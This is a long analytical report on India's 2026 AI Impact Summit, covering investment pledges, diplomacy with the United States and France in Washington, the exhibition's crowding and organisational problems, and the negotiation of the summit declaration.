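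Adding such announcements together is risky. AirTrunk's plan works out at about $6 billion per gigawatt, Tata's at $8 billion and Adani's at $20 billion, presumably because some include the chips or the power supply and others only the building. Some announcements may also overlap, if one company builds a data centre and another pledges money to rent it.

Much less has been finished. Jabil, an American manufacturer, opened a plant in Pune in June that makes parts for data centres, according to ANI's *AI Data Centres* (2026). The three chip plants are also running. The government has widely publicised its totals for pledges but doesn't appear to have published a total for money spent. In September the commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, was still saying that the government expected the $200 billion, according to IANS's *Govt expects $200 billion investment potential in India’s data centre industry*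 (2026).

Forecasts of capacity give some reason to doubt the pledges. The government projected a nearly tenfold rise by 2030, but Open Magazine reported in August only that capacity should more than double by then. AirTrunk's 5 gigawatts alone would raise capacity to six times the government's starting figure.

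## The case India and France made in Washington

Vaishnaw had mostly courted companies in Davos, but in Washington India also had to win over the US government. On 30 January 2026, ten days after the Davos panel, the Indian and French ambassadors to the United States, Vinay Kwatra and Laurent Bili, spoke together at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a foreign policy think tank, about how the New Delhi summit would follow on from the one in Paris.

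The United States had refused to sign the Paris statement. If it had refused again, the summit series would have lacked the support of the country where most of the leading AI companies are based.

### The American position in January 2026

The Trump administration wanted other countries to buy American AI and didn't want them to write international rules for it. Kratsios (2025) told Asian and Pacific ministers in August that the United States meant to be "the global partner of choice" in AI (*Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*). The month before, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to speed up exports of the "American AI stack", from chips and servers to models and applications, according to Raja Mohan (2026) in *India and the United States*. A summit about adopting AI suited this policy, but a declaration negotiated among dozens of governments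 might not.

India and the United States had bad relations on trade and better ones on technology. Modi and Trump had launched a technology initiative called TRUST at the White House on 13 February 2025, two days after the Paris summit ended (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, *100 Days of TRUST and Trump*, 2025). It was supposed to produce a joint roadmap for AI infrastructure. The two countries then clashed over tariffs, and Trump's involvement in the India–Pakistan conflict of May 2025 angered India. By late January 2026 the United States was charging a 25% "reciprocal" tariff on Indian goods and another 25% because India bought Russian oil.

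India was also worried about chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration had issued a rule that capped India's imports of GPUs. Trump repealed it, but other export controls remained. In December 2025 Washington had also launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure supplies of chips, AI infrastructure and critical minerals with less dependence on China. India was not yet a member.

India's diplomats responded by talking about business. Kwatra had already invited American companies to become "valuable partners in India's AI journey" at a Washington roundtable in December, according to The Week's *Kwatra invites US industries to partner in India’s AI journey* (2025). At a January event, Sunayna Dabas, who handles technology at the Indian embassy, said the United States had the research laboratories, cloud companies and venture capital, while India had scale and talent. She listed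 the summit's objectives as impact, accessibility and safety, in that order. But she also said AI should be "governed through collective stewardship", an idea the Trump administration was unlikely to endorse.

### The ambassadors' panel

Kwatra presented the summit mainly as the first in the series to take place in the Global South. He said its purpose was to make AI "available, accessible, and scalable for people at large", as quoted in The Sentinel's *India, France frame AI Impact Summit as global south milestone*. He said India wanted a comprehensive declaration covering all three themes. He also thought AI would spread quickly in India because people there are comfortable with new technology. *India-AI Impact Summit 2026 to Focus on “People, Planet, and Progress”* (Jayaraman, 2026) gives the fullest account of the day.

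The organisers had defined the Planet theme as AI that uses fewer resources and helps with climate and environmental problems, but Kwatra described it as technology "not centred just on a particular geography", according to News India Times' *Indian ambassador to US Vinay Mohan Kwatra highlights “impact”, “democratisation of AI”* (2026). That is an argument about access, which the other two themes already covered. He may just have been speaking loosely, but his definition was convenient in Washington because the US government disliked climate policy.

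Bili stressed continuity with the Paris summit, which he argued had already turned the discussion towards practical applications and investment. India was saying something very similar about its own summit. "We want to go further on implementation," he said. France planned side events in New Delhi on two subjects from Paris, sustainable AI and AI in the public interest. Macron would bring several ministers, researchers and business people.

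Kwatra cared most about who gets to use AI, while Bili wanted the projects launched in Paris to continue. The two ambassadors didn't disagree openly, and their governments had little reason to.

Ajay Sood, the Indian government's Principal Scientific Adviser, spoke by video and gave the environmental argument that Kwatra had left out. He cited estimates that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and would use 945 by 2030. He also put more weight on safety and standards than either ambassador. He thought the summit should be judged by whether AI's capabilities produced "widely shared public value".

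### The rest of the conference

The keynote speaker was Romesh Wadhwani, an Indian-American software entrepreneur whose name is on the CSIS centre that co-hosted the conference. He compared four approaches to AI: American dominance, Chinese political control, European regulation, and Indian "practical innovation" with few laws to slow it down. He predicted that the number of AI agents would grow from under 5 million in 2025 to between 1 and 5 billion within five years, and that they could run whole businesses except for the board and some senior managers. At the low end of his assumed growth rate of over 200% a year, 5 million agents would become about 1.2 billion in five years, which is consistent with his lower figure. If he is right, India's light regulation would leave its IT and outsourcing workers badly exposed, a danger that Assam's Syedain Abbasi had raised in Guwahati.

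The second panel, on governance, brought together Russ Headlee of the State Department, Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation and Shana Mansbach of Fathom, an AI governance non-profit that had also paid for the conference. On the third panel, representatives of Microsoft, Google and FICCI, an Indian business federation, discussed AI innovation in India.

CSIS's *Exploring Global AI Policy Priorities Ahead of the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) had also advertised discussion of AI-driven development in the Global South, but the agenda had no panel on it. Kwatra and Sood had to cover the subject. India was the only developing country with an official on the programme.

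### Google's event and the Stimson Center's

Two other Washington think tanks had held official pre-summit events in the previous ten days.

| Date | Organisers | Declared support | Officials who spoke or were due to speak | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Center for Data Innovation; The Dialogue | Google | Indian embassy, State Department | Adoption, computing power and regulation |
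| 27 January | Stimson Center | MeitY and Indian embassy | Indian embassy | Open-weight models |
| 30 January | CSIS | Fathom | Both ambassadors, Sood, State Department | Paris, New Delhi and AI governance |

Google sponsored the first event and held it at its government affairs office, according to ORF America's *Presentation* (2026). The agenda in ITIF's *Advancing Multilateral AI Partnerships* (2026) lists three Google employees, including David Weller, who also spoke at CSIS. The Stimson Center thanked the ministry and the embassy for their "support". It is unclear whether this included money.

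At the Google event, Han Sheng Chia of the Center for Global Development, who works with Indian non-profits on farming, literacy and maternal health, said people often have no way to access a good model (Omaar and Kertai, 2026, *Event Recap*). They need services that work by voice or text message on a weak connection. Omaar and Kertai concluded that the United States should help improve this infrastructure and not just sell better models.

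Behnaz Kibria of Google Cloud argued that fair access to computing also requires data centres inside India, because they respond faster and let developers keep sensitive data in the country. She cited Google's own $15 billion hub as an example. Her technical point is sound, but developers who use the hub will still rent computing from Google.

Jeffrey Bean of ORF America, a think tank that works on US–India relations, proposed the cheaper option of filling Indian data centres with used GPUs that have been tested and recertified. Companies training the largest models want the newest chips, but answering questions with a finished model takes much less computing power. However, older chips generally use more electricity per answer, so they are less economical where electricity is expensive.

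The companies' requests on regulation were close to American policy. Weller wanted rules that support innovation and competitiveness alongside safety. Ridhika Batra of the Mahindra Group, an Indian conglomerate, asked for predictable rules across countries, and Olivia Igbokwe-Curry of Amazon Web Services warned against using "sovereignty" as a cover for protectionism.

The Stimson Center's discussion, held online because of winter weather, was about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In the transcript, *Democratizing AI* (2026), Vivan Amin of Microsoft Research compared using a closed model to "renting intelligence". The customer can't inspect the model or control when the supplier changes it. An Indian company that downloads an open-weight model can examine it, adapt it to local languages and keep running it.

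Jibu Elias, a former head of research at IndiaAI, supported this but pointed out that whoever adapts a model also takes over the work of testing and documenting it, which many Indian companies are still learning to do. He wanted the two countries to share safety tests for open-weight models and agree on what companies should disclose, without trying to write identical laws.

Anand Raghuraman of Mastercard asked the summit to help small businesses defend themselves against AI-driven cyberattacks. He said attackers can now expand by buying more computing power, while defenders still have to hire people. He also thought TRUST had partly protected AI cooperation from the trade dispute, but said visas, export controls and power supplies could still disrupt it.

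An audience member brought up India's consultation on a compulsory licence under which AI companies would pay for the content used in training. Fees would be based on global revenue, so American companies would presumably pay a large share. Elias didn't expect India to promote the plan as a model for other countries, and said the government was still only exploring it.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank concerned with technological rivalry, had separately been drafting recommendations for both governments. It worked on them with ORF America at a dialogue in New Delhi, according to SCSP's *The U.S.–India AI Moment*. SCSP's resulting *U.S. India AI and Emerging Technology Compact* (2026) proposes a coalition of public bodies and companies, and joint procedures for sharing information about AI-related cyber threats. It also aims to make American and Indian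 AI platforms "the global standard, outcompeting adversarial alternatives". India's diplomats were describing the summit in much less confrontational terms because they also wanted China's signature.

### How an event became official, and whether anyone listened

Any government, university, company, non-profit or think tank could apply through an online form to hold a pre-summit event. IndiaAI assessed applicants' experience and their ability to run an international event on the summit's themes. Successful applicants could use the summit's branding and appear in its global programme. In return they had to send the organisers a report within seven days. Applicants could also ask to hold an event at the summit itself.

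IndiaAI told applicants that they could help shape the summit's "deliberations and outcomes". The organisers of the Google event went further and promised that it would "feed directly into the New Delhi Summit agenda". The government published a tentative day-by-day agenda the day after the event. A speaker or session could still have changed, but the event came too late to influence the agenda's structure.

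The CSIS conference took place on the second-to-last day of the period that IndiaAI allowed for pre-summit events. Its report was due on 6 February, and by 10 February the Council of the EU was circulating a draft declaration whose passage on trusted AI was already final. Earlier events probably had a better chance of influencing the summit. According to AI Spectrum India, brainstorming sessions in Oslo, Tokyo, New York and Paris helped shape the working groups' themes.

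IndiaAI doesn't appear to have published the event reports or explained how it used them. There were more than 300 events by the end of December, so reading the reports properly would have taken a lot of work. But Indian officials took part in all three Washington events, so Kwatra or Dabas could tell New Delhi directly what the Americans had said. The organisers therefore probably heard the main requests, but there is no good evidence that they changed anything as a result.

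The events were probably more useful as advertising. They gave Indian diplomats a friendly audience of American officials and companies in the weeks when both were deciding whether to travel to the summit.

### What France gave and gained

France had already co-chaired the Paris summit with India and backed India's bid to host the next one, and it was the partner country for the working group on efficient AI. Macron's promised visit also helped, because other leaders are more likely to attend a summit if the previous host is coming. Bili's appearance in Washington required very little of France, but it showed an American audience that a major European government supported the summit.

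In return, France got a chance to keep its own projects going, which a new host can easily drop. The side events gave the Paris projects on sustainable and public-interest AI another year of attention, and the working group wrote some of the same concerns about energy into the New Delhi documents.

The cooperation continued after the summit. When France hosted the G7 in Evian in June, Pratyush Kumar, a co-founder of Sarvam, joined a small group of technology leaders for a discussion with heads of government, according to IANS's *India AI firm joins G7 tech talks in France* (2026). The invitation was good publicity for a company with models well behind the best American ones, but it didn't guarantee any business.

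### What the American delegation said in New Delhi

Dabas had promised a "very high-power delegation" but wouldn't say who was in it. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science and technology office, led it. Jacob Helberg of the State Department, William Kimmitt of the Commerce Department and Sergio Gor, the ambassador to India, joined him, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The group ranked lower than the one in Paris, where Vice President Vance had spoken, but it included the officials responsible for selling American technology abroad.

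Kratsios welcomed the series' move from safety to action to impact, but doubted that the new names were much more than "cosmetic". "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said. He said the United Nations' dialogue on AI governance kept up an atmosphere of fear, and called climate and equity "ideological, risk-focused obsessions". France and India had promoted similar subjects in Washington three weeks earlier.

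His alternative was "real AI sovereignty", by which he meant that countries should own and use the best technology available, usually American, while their own companies developed. He said that no country could build everything itself. He announced several programmes to support this:

- The National Champions Initiative would add partner countries' AI companies to American export packages, so an Indian language model might run on American chips and cloud services.
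- The Tech Prosperity Corps, part of the Peace Corps, would send technical volunteers to help countries use AI in public services.
- A new World Bank fund and several American agencies would help countries pay for AI.
- A standards initiative would work on making AI agents secure and able to work together.

Brookings took the references to sovereignty as a sign that the United States was willing to adapt its offer to local needs. Parts of the offer resemble what speakers had asked for on 20 January, especially the "last-mile support" from volunteers. But the export programme behind it was more than six months old, so the Washington events at most helped to shape the details. The White House announcement gives no dollar figure for any of the programmes.

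Kratsios had also warned countries against joining international efforts that were "purely symbolic". MeriTalk reports that the United States then endorsed the New Delhi declaration, even though it contained no concrete commitments. The outreach succeeded in that India got the signature France had failed to get. The wording probably mattered more than the diplomacy, because the text required nothing of Washington and didn't mention safety or risk. Trump had also made the endorsement easier in early February by agreeing to cut the reciprocal tariff to 18% and remove the penalty for buying Russian oil after Modi agreed to stop buying it, according to *India joins U.S. ‘Pax Silica’ semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions* (Roy, 2026).

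### Pax Silica and the bilateral agreement

India's bilateral agreements with the United States were more specific about what each side wanted. On 20 February India joined Pax Silica, whose members already included Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel. The coalition is meant to make its members less dependent on China for chip materials and manufacturing. Raja Mohan, who emphasises raw materials such as quartz and polysilicon, thinks Washington was betting on India's industrial base as an alternative source. India hoped for steadier supplies for its chip plants and better access to American AI.

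The two governments also issued a joint statement on an "AI Opportunity Partnership". In the text reprinted in Kerala Kaumudi's *Crucial joint announcement; India and the US emerging as key strategic partners* (2026), they promised to adopt "pro-innovation" regulation, strengthen supplies of energy, minerals and chips, and encourage private investment. They planned to cooperate on data centres and on access to computing power and processors. The statement does not specify a number of chips, an amount of money or a deadline.

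India accepted much American language in this text, including a wish to move beyond "the paralysis of fear". American companies could also use the pledge on regulation to argue against the compulsory licence for training data. But Raja Mohan says closer cooperation was effectively lifting India out of the second tier where Biden's chip rule had placed it. Trump had repealed that rule the year before, however, so the partnership's practical value depends on how Washington treats later exports.

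Officials followed up in April, when India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, met Helberg in Washington and the two agreed to continue the work on AI and critical minerals, according to Onmanorama's *India, US deepen tech ties under Pax Silica* (2026).

### The test in June

The American restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June also barred foreign nationals from a second model, Mythos 5, and the company cut off access to both worldwide without warning. In New Delhi, Kratsios had said of what American companies would build for partner countries, "They build it; it's yours." That may be true of a data centre on Indian soil, but not of a closed model. Amin had warned at the Stimson Center that customers of such models don't control whether the models stay available.

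Krishnan, MeitY's top official, raised the matter on the sidelines of a Pax Silica summit in Washington later that month. He told Seth (2026), in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*, that American officials had assured India that access to technology, "once it is provided, will not be cut off". He described this as an "understanding", and it depends on the administration's willingness to keep it. It doesn't cover models that Washington never lets India have, and Krishnan said American officials were considering a way to review models before release.

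India sensibly concluded that it should avoid relying too heavily on any one country. Krishnan made this point in Washington and thought the Americans had acknowledged it, according to *India Hopeful on Continued AI Access After US Assurance* (Patel, 2026).

At the same meeting, Helberg announced that 35 countries had signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity. Much of it follows the text India had agreed to in February, although the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' version, *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, replaces "free enterprise" with "innovation, and fair competition" in one passage. The Trump administration was evidently willing to sign international texts about AI if it could organise them around American technology and supply chains.

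## The programme, the exhibition and the guest list

The ministry in New Delhi was still working out how big the summit would be while India's diplomats promoted it in Washington. On 20 January 2026 the Press Information Bureau expected more than 400 exhibitors and 150,000 visitors. In a revised briefing the next day, it expected more than 300 exhibitors and gave no figure for visitors. By the government's count, about 600,000 people came, and many struggled on the first day to get in, find water or pay for lunch.

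### The programme

Both briefings had the same agenda.

| Date | Main events planned |
|---|---|
| 16 February | Exhibition opens |
| 17 February | Release of the casebooks; seminar on applied AI; contest for women innovators |
| 18 February | Research symposium; industry session; contest for women innovators continues; summit dinner |
| 19 February | Opening ceremony; leaders' plenary; chief executives' roundtable |
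| 20 February | Council of the Global Partnership on AI |

Keynotes, panels and roundtables ran alongside these events on all five days at Bharat Mandapam and two other New Delhi halls, Sushma Swaraj Bhawan and Ambedkar Bhawan.

The casebooks describe existing uses of AI in health, energy, education, agriculture, gender empowerment and accessibility so that people elsewhere can learn from them. The Global AI Impact Commons had much the same purpose, but a casebook is easier to deliver because nobody has to maintain it after publication.

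IIIT Hyderabad, an Indian technology university, was the academic partner for the research symposium. The plan included plenary sessions, talks by international researchers, and separate presentations and posters for work from the Global South. According to News On AIR (2025), Krishnan wanted researchers to exchange methods and evidence about AI's effects. This was useful because the summit had promised measurable impact without saying how to measure it.

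The organisers received more than 700 proposals for sessions. The January briefings don't explain who chose among them or by what criteria. By the end of the month, the organisers planned to hold more than 500 events, according to Lokmat Times. If all of these had started as proposals, the organisers would have accepted about 70%. The true share was probably lower, since the ministry also had its own events, but the selection doesn't look very strict. Accepting so many sessions gave more people a chance to speak, but it also left the organisers with hundreds of rooms, times and speakers to confirm. On Monday, some of Tuesday's panellists were still waiting for confirmation, according to The Express Tribune's *India's AI Summit opening in New Delhi marred by long queues, confusion*.

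The eight regional conferences, in Meghalaya, Gujarat, Odisha, Madhya Pradesh, Uttar Pradesh, Rajasthan, Kerala and Telangana, were supposed to supply some of the content and identify gaps in what each region could do. Construction World's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 Draws Strong Global Participation* reports that at a briefing in late January Krishnan counted only seven, so one may have been late or the ministry may have stopped counting it. The conferences were probably more useful for collecting examples than for shaping the programme, because they continued into January and the first version of the agenda is dated 16 January.

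Three contests offered prizes:

- **AI for ALL** was open to students, professionals, researchers and startups whose tools could be used widely, for example in city transport. It offered awards of up to ₹2.5 crore (25 million rupees, or very roughly 280,000 US dollars).
- **AI by HER** offered the same amount to women working on public problems. NITI Aayog's platform for women entrepreneurs helped to run it.
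- **YUVAi** was for people aged 13 to 21, alone or in teams, and offered prizes worth up to ₹85 lakh (8.5 million rupees).

The three contests together offered at most ₹5.85 crore. Each of the two larger ones offered slightly less than the ₹2.61 crore the government gave Genloop, the smallest of its awards to the twelve companies building foundation models.

A prize of that size would help a small team, but it wouldn't pay to roll out a tool across a state. The organisers also promised to show selected entries at the summit, and that publicity was probably worth more than the money.

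### Two briefings in two days

The briefings of 20 and 21 January are nearly identical, but the second lowers the number of exhibitors, drops the visitor forecast, and adds that the exhibitors would come from 30 countries and that the numbers could change. It gives the number of pavilions as more than ten at the top and seven further down, which suggests that somebody edited it in a hurry.

The ministry didn't explain the changes. Most likely, somebody checked the first version and removed figures that the organisers couldn't yet support. The process for allotting space would have made a firm count difficult. According to The Samikhsya's *India AI Impact Expo 2026*, organisations filled in an online form, and the organisers reviewed it, replied by email and only then gave details of the booth and its cost.

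By the end of January the ministry was expecting more than 840 exhibitors, about 500 more than nine days earlier. Most of the increase probably came from including startups in the count. News On AIR's *India AI Impact Summit registers over 35,000 participants* mentions a showcase of more than 500 startups, and adding these to the 300 exhibitors gives roughly the new total. During the summit, Digital India's *AI Moves from Labs to Life* (2026) still gave the figure as more than 300. The difference between 300 and 400 therefore matters less than it seems, because officials were counting different things.

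The visitor forecast mattered much more, because caterers, guards and gate staff all needed it to plan. A forecast of 150,000 visitors over five days works out to 30,000 a day. The government magazine New India Samachar (2026) gives a higher forecast of 250,000, or 50,000 a day. More than 70,000 people came on the first day, exceeding both daily averages.

The organisers had some warning of the demand. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026 begins in New Delhi* (2026) reports 35,000 registrations by early February and more than 200,000 by the opening day. Entry was free, and Krishnan said that visitor passes were oversubscribed, according to LexisNexis (2026). Free entry suited a summit about wider access, but it meant there was no ticket price to limit demand. The organisers could have limited daily passes instead.

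### Who accepted

Heads of state and government came at Modi's invitation, while the ministry pursued company chiefs, as Vaishnaw did in Davos. On 29 December Krishnan said that about 50 chief executives and founders had accepted. The Week's *PM to inaugurate expo opening ceremony of India AI Impact Summit* (2025) lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of Adobe, Salesforce, Qualcomm and FedEx, and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates. Sources expected Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI, but Krishnan did not name them among the confirmed guests.

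By the end of January the ministry had confirmations from 15 heads of state or government, more than 40 ministers, and more than 100 "CEOs and CXOs". A CXO is any of a company's top officers, such as its finance or technology chief. In early February the ministry expected just over 40 chief executives, so most of the 100 were probably other top officers.

Gates was the most prominent guest to withdraw, pulling out of a keynote on 19 February. The Gates Foundation said this was to keep attention on the summit's priorities, according to WTOP. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Google's Sundar Pichai attended.

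The official list of leaders, *World Leaders at the India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (High Commission of India, Colombo, 2026), has 20 names. Fifteen are presidents or prime ministers. The others are three vice-presidents, the crown prince of Abu Dhabi and the hereditary prince of Liechtenstein, who acts as head of state there.

Eleven of the 20 leaders on the list came from Europe, which is surprising because India presented the summit as a milestone for the Global South. Krishnan had hoped for many countries from Africa and Latin America. The list has three leaders from South America and two from Africa, both from Indian Ocean island states (Mauritius and Seychelles). Other African countries may have sent ministers, since the list also includes more than 45 unnamed ministerial delegations.

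India formally invited China and announced the invitation publicly, according to CIO Insider's *PM Modi to Inaugurate AI Impact Summit* (2025). The invitation was a diplomatic gesture as well as a practical one, because relations were improving only slowly. Hocalwire's *China to Join US at India’s Global AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported on 10 February that China had confirmed, but a few days later StratNews Global's *New Delhi Rolls Out Red Carpet For Largest Global Meet On AI* (2026) called its participation unconfirmed. No Chinese leader was on the official list, but China gave India what it most needed by endorsing the declaration.

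The dates made attendance harder. The summit coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, as the American scholar Alondra Nelson noted in remarks reported by Brookings. India had chosen 19 and 20 February by October, when both were already on the calendar.

Pakistan wasn't on the list of leaders either. India announced an invitation to China but doesn't appear to have announced one to Pakistan, which it had fought nine months earlier. The public record doesn't show whether India left Pakistan out or Pakistan stayed away.

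### Forecast and outcome

Jitin Prasada, MeitY's junior minister, gave parliament most of the final figures on 27 March, as Rediff's *Galgotias University Removed from AI Expo* (2026) reports.

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Exhibitors | over 400 on 20 January; over 300 on 21 January; over 840 by the end of January | more than 900 |
| Visitors | over 150,000 on 20 January; no figure on 21 January | about 600,000 |
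| Countries | more than 100 | more than 100 |
| Heads of state or government | 15–20 in December; 15 confirmed by 30 January | 22, or 20 "world leaders" by the foreign ministry's count |
| Ministerial delegations | more than 50 countries in December | 45 |
| Company chiefs | about 50 in December; over 100, with other executives, in January | no total in Prasada's reply |

The count of 22 leaders is probably generous, given who was on the official list.

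Vaishnaw said on 20 February that more than 500,000 people had visited, according to News On AIR's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with strong global endorsement* (2026). The organisers had closed the venue to the public on the 19th for the leaders' events. If 70,000 people came on Monday, the other three public days would have had to average more than 140,000. That is possible, but the total probably includes repeat visits. The exhibition then stayed open for a sixth day, 21 February, which could account for most of the remaining 100,000.

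The later days seem to have been busier than Monday, even if the true figures were somewhat lower. But most of the reported trouble happened on Monday, so crowd size can't fully explain it.

### What went wrong on the first day

Modi's visit caused the biggest disruption. Exhibitors told reporters that security staff made them leave around midday without warning, and the gates stayed shut until about 6 p.m., according to Fortune's *Inside India's AI Impact Summit* (2026). The exhibition lost roughly half its first day. Maitreya Wagh, a co-founder of the voice AI startup Bolna, wrote on X about being unable to reach the company's booth.

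The organisers chose to open the exhibition to the public on the same day as the Prime Minister's visit. Krishnan had announced in December that Modi would inaugurate the exhibition, so they had seven weeks to plan for it. But the January agendas list only the exhibition and ordinary sessions for 16 February, so visitors who relied on them had no reason to expect a closure. The organisers could have avoided most of this trouble by having Modi open the exhibition the evening before or by admitting the public from Tuesday.

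MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that entry codes failed to scan and that guards refused to let some people in or out for hours. It puts the first day's crowd at about 80,000, slightly above Vaishnaw's figure. One visitor told Fortune of spending three hours in traffic and then two in a queue.

The shortage of food and water had several causes that made one another worse. The Tribune's *Chaos marks Day 1 of AI Impact Summit* reports that guards didn't allow visitors to bring food, and a visitor in The Wire's *Long Queues, Poor Planning and Allegations of Theft* listed water among the prohibited items. People therefore depended on the stalls inside. Many stalls took only cash because the venue had no working WiFi and mobile data was unreliable, even though India was presenting its digital payment system at the summit as an example to the world. Some stalls also ran out of ingredients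 and couldn't restock quickly enough, probably because they had prepared for a smaller crowd, though no caterer has confirmed this.

The theft is also connected to the security sweep. NeoSapien, an Indian startup, was showing wearable AI devices when guards arrived to clear the hall at noon. Its co-founder, Dhananjay Yadav, asked to stay and show them to Modi, and one officer agreed, but the company later found that the devices had been stolen. The Independent's *India’s flagship AI summit descends into chaos amid long queues* also reports complaints about overlapping security instructions. The organisers had emptied the hall without giving exhibitors a clear way to protect or collect their goods. Police recovered the devices, but the company had missed much of the day it paid for.

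### The robot dog

On Wednesday, the organisers expelled Galgotias University, a private university near Delhi. A staff member had told DD News, a state broadcaster, that the university's centre had developed a robot dog called Orion. The robot was a Unitree Go2, which anyone can buy from the Chinese company Unitree, according to tabla!'s *Government Warns Against Misinformation After Galgotias Robodog Row at AI Summit* (2026).

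Software Technology Parks of India, which managed the exhibition, allotted space first come, first served, subject to availability and the layout of the venue. Upadhyay (2026) obtained this information through a freedom of information request and reported it in *RTI reveals Rs 67 crore earned from India AI Impact Expo 2026*. This method fills a hall quickly but doesn't select the best exhibits. The organisers reviewed applications, but the accounts of the process don't mention any check on who had made the products.

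However, a stricter review might not have caught this case, because a university can reasonably show a robot it has bought for teaching, and the false claim came in an interview. The organisers lacked a rule that exhibitors must label other companies' products, and someone to walk round the hall and enforce it. Moneylife's *AI Expo* reports that Vaishnaw shared a video of the robot and later deleted it, which made the embarrassment worse.

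Krishnan responded that exhibitors should show only their own genuine work. He said the government wasn't judging the university's technical claims and wanted to avoid a controversy, according to Outlook India's *Misinformation Can't Be Encouraged* (2026). The university apologised and blamed a poorly informed representative.

Vaishnaw had also apologised for the first day. Millennium Post's *Minister Vaishnaw apologises for AI Summit Day 1 issues, promises smoother experience* reports that he pointed to the size of the crowd, said the organisation was now "very smooth" and announced a war room to deal with complaints. This was a fair response to the queues, but the size of the crowd didn't explain the timing of Modi's visit. Digital Watch reports that at the closing press conference he admitted to "some bad choices" among the exhibitors and said the government had acted against them immediately.

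### Whether it was mainly a trade fair

The organisers were open about the exhibition's commercial purpose. In January the Press Information Bureau called it a "business-focused platform" that would bring innovators and investors together. Upadhyay found that exhibition space brought in about ₹67 crore. The government had spent ₹65 crore on the summit by 9 March, according to The Tribune's *Rs 65 crore spent on India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The exhibition may have covered most of the government's costs, although later bills could have raised them.

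Critics objected that business had taken over the rest of the summit too. In *India’s AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, Sinha (2026) argued that France and India had treated their summits as trade events for attracting private investment. He cited an analysis of the programme by the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, which found that talk of democratising AI had not led to more space for subjects such as privacy and discrimination. He would have preferred India to bring together middle powers (countries other than the United States and China) to pool resources and depend less on large technology companies.

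The foundation's director, Gupta (2026), was harsher. In *India’s ‘AI Impact Summit’ Promises Little More Than Spectacle*, he wrote that the authorities had repaired a main road in New Delhi and forced homeless people off it in the week before the opening of the summit, whose slogan was "Welfare for All, Happiness of All". Cost kept other people away. Computer Weekly's *India AI Impact Summit begins* reports hotel rooms at up to $6,000 a night, which most small organisations would be unable to afford.

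Vaishnaw told reporters that the summit had involved 250,000 students and set a Guinness World Record, for 250,946 pledges to use AI responsibly collected in 24 hours in a campaign with the chipmaker Intel. BOOM's *India's AI Summit Was a Trade Fair Dressed in Sanskrit* mocked measuring responsible AI this way, and a pledge is at best weak evidence that a student learned anything.

Much of the week was like a trade fair, but that isn't as damaging as the critics suggest. India wanted governments, hospitals and farms to use AI, and a health official who needs a diagnostic tool can learn a lot by trying several in one hall and questioning the people who made them. Nelson criticised civil society's exclusion from the main discussions, but also welcomed that this was the first summit in the series open to people without an invitation.

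Sinha's objection is stronger on priorities. The organisers held a roundtable for chief executives on the same day as the leaders' plenary, but nothing comparable for civil society. They also judged the exhibition mostly by its size. The figures Prasada gave parliament cover exhibitors, visitors, online views and investment pledges, but not how many hospitals, schools or ministries went on to use something they had seen there.

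## The declaration, the company commitments and the handover to Geneva

Governments had settled the main text before the summit opened at Bharat Mandapam. When leaders met there on 19 February, only the list of endorsers was still undecided.

The best record of the drafting comes from Brussels, because the European Commission needed the member states' approval before it could endorse anything for the EU. On 15 January, national officials received the Commission's plan to join talks on a statement, according to the Council of the EU's *Commission’s intention to enter into discussions* (2026). By 10 February they had a draft marked "revised", so there must have been at least one earlier version. The Council of the EU's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), dated 13 February, contains the same text. Another Council notice shows that approval of the text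 was on the agenda for the member states' ambassadors on 18 February, the day before the leaders' plenary.

The version that India's Ministry of External Affairs published after the summit has only small corrections to the Council of the EU's February draft, such as "complementarity" for "complimentarily". The draft did not yet name the endorsers and used the placeholders A, B and C instead.

Settling the text early is normal diplomatic practice, but it meant that ideas raised at the summit couldn't be included. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a $3 billion global AI fund in a speech at the summit, according to The Asia Group (2026), a consultancy. India had asked governments in November who would pay for poorer countries' access to AI, and such a fund might have been part of the answer, but the declaration doesn't mention it.

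### What the seven parts contain

Each working group has its own part of the declaration, in which governments acknowledge the documents the group produced.

| Part of the declaration | Working group | What governments do |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI Resources | Democratising AI resources | take note of the charter on access to AI |
| Economic Growth and Social Good | Economic growth and social good | take note of the Global AI Impact Commons |
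| Secure and Trusted AI | Safe and trusted AI | recognise the development of the Trusted AI Commons and its guidance note |
| Science | Science | take note of the network of research institutions |
| Access for Social Empowerment | Inclusion for social empowerment | take note of plans for a platform for exchanging lessons |
| Human Capital | Human capital | take note of the reskilling principles and a playbook |
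| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | Resilience, innovation and efficiency | recognise that the principles on efficient AI "would guide us"; take note of a playbook |

Apart from the change from "Safe" to "Secure", the only heading that differs in substance from its group's name is "Access", which replaced "Inclusion". DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), another consultancy's account, reports that "inclusivity" was a central theme of Modi's speech but is missing from the text. It adds that outside pressure seems to have softened some provisions.

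The declaration omits other terms too. It mentions the inclusion group's Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI only as an unnamed platform. The human capital group's playbook on "equitable" transitions is apparently the one that governments call a playbook on "AI workforce development". The words "climate", "equity" and "rights" don't appear. Kratsios attacked climate and equity by name in New Delhi, so the simplest explanation is that the drafters avoided terms that might have stopped the United States from signing. As with "safety", no government has confirmed this.

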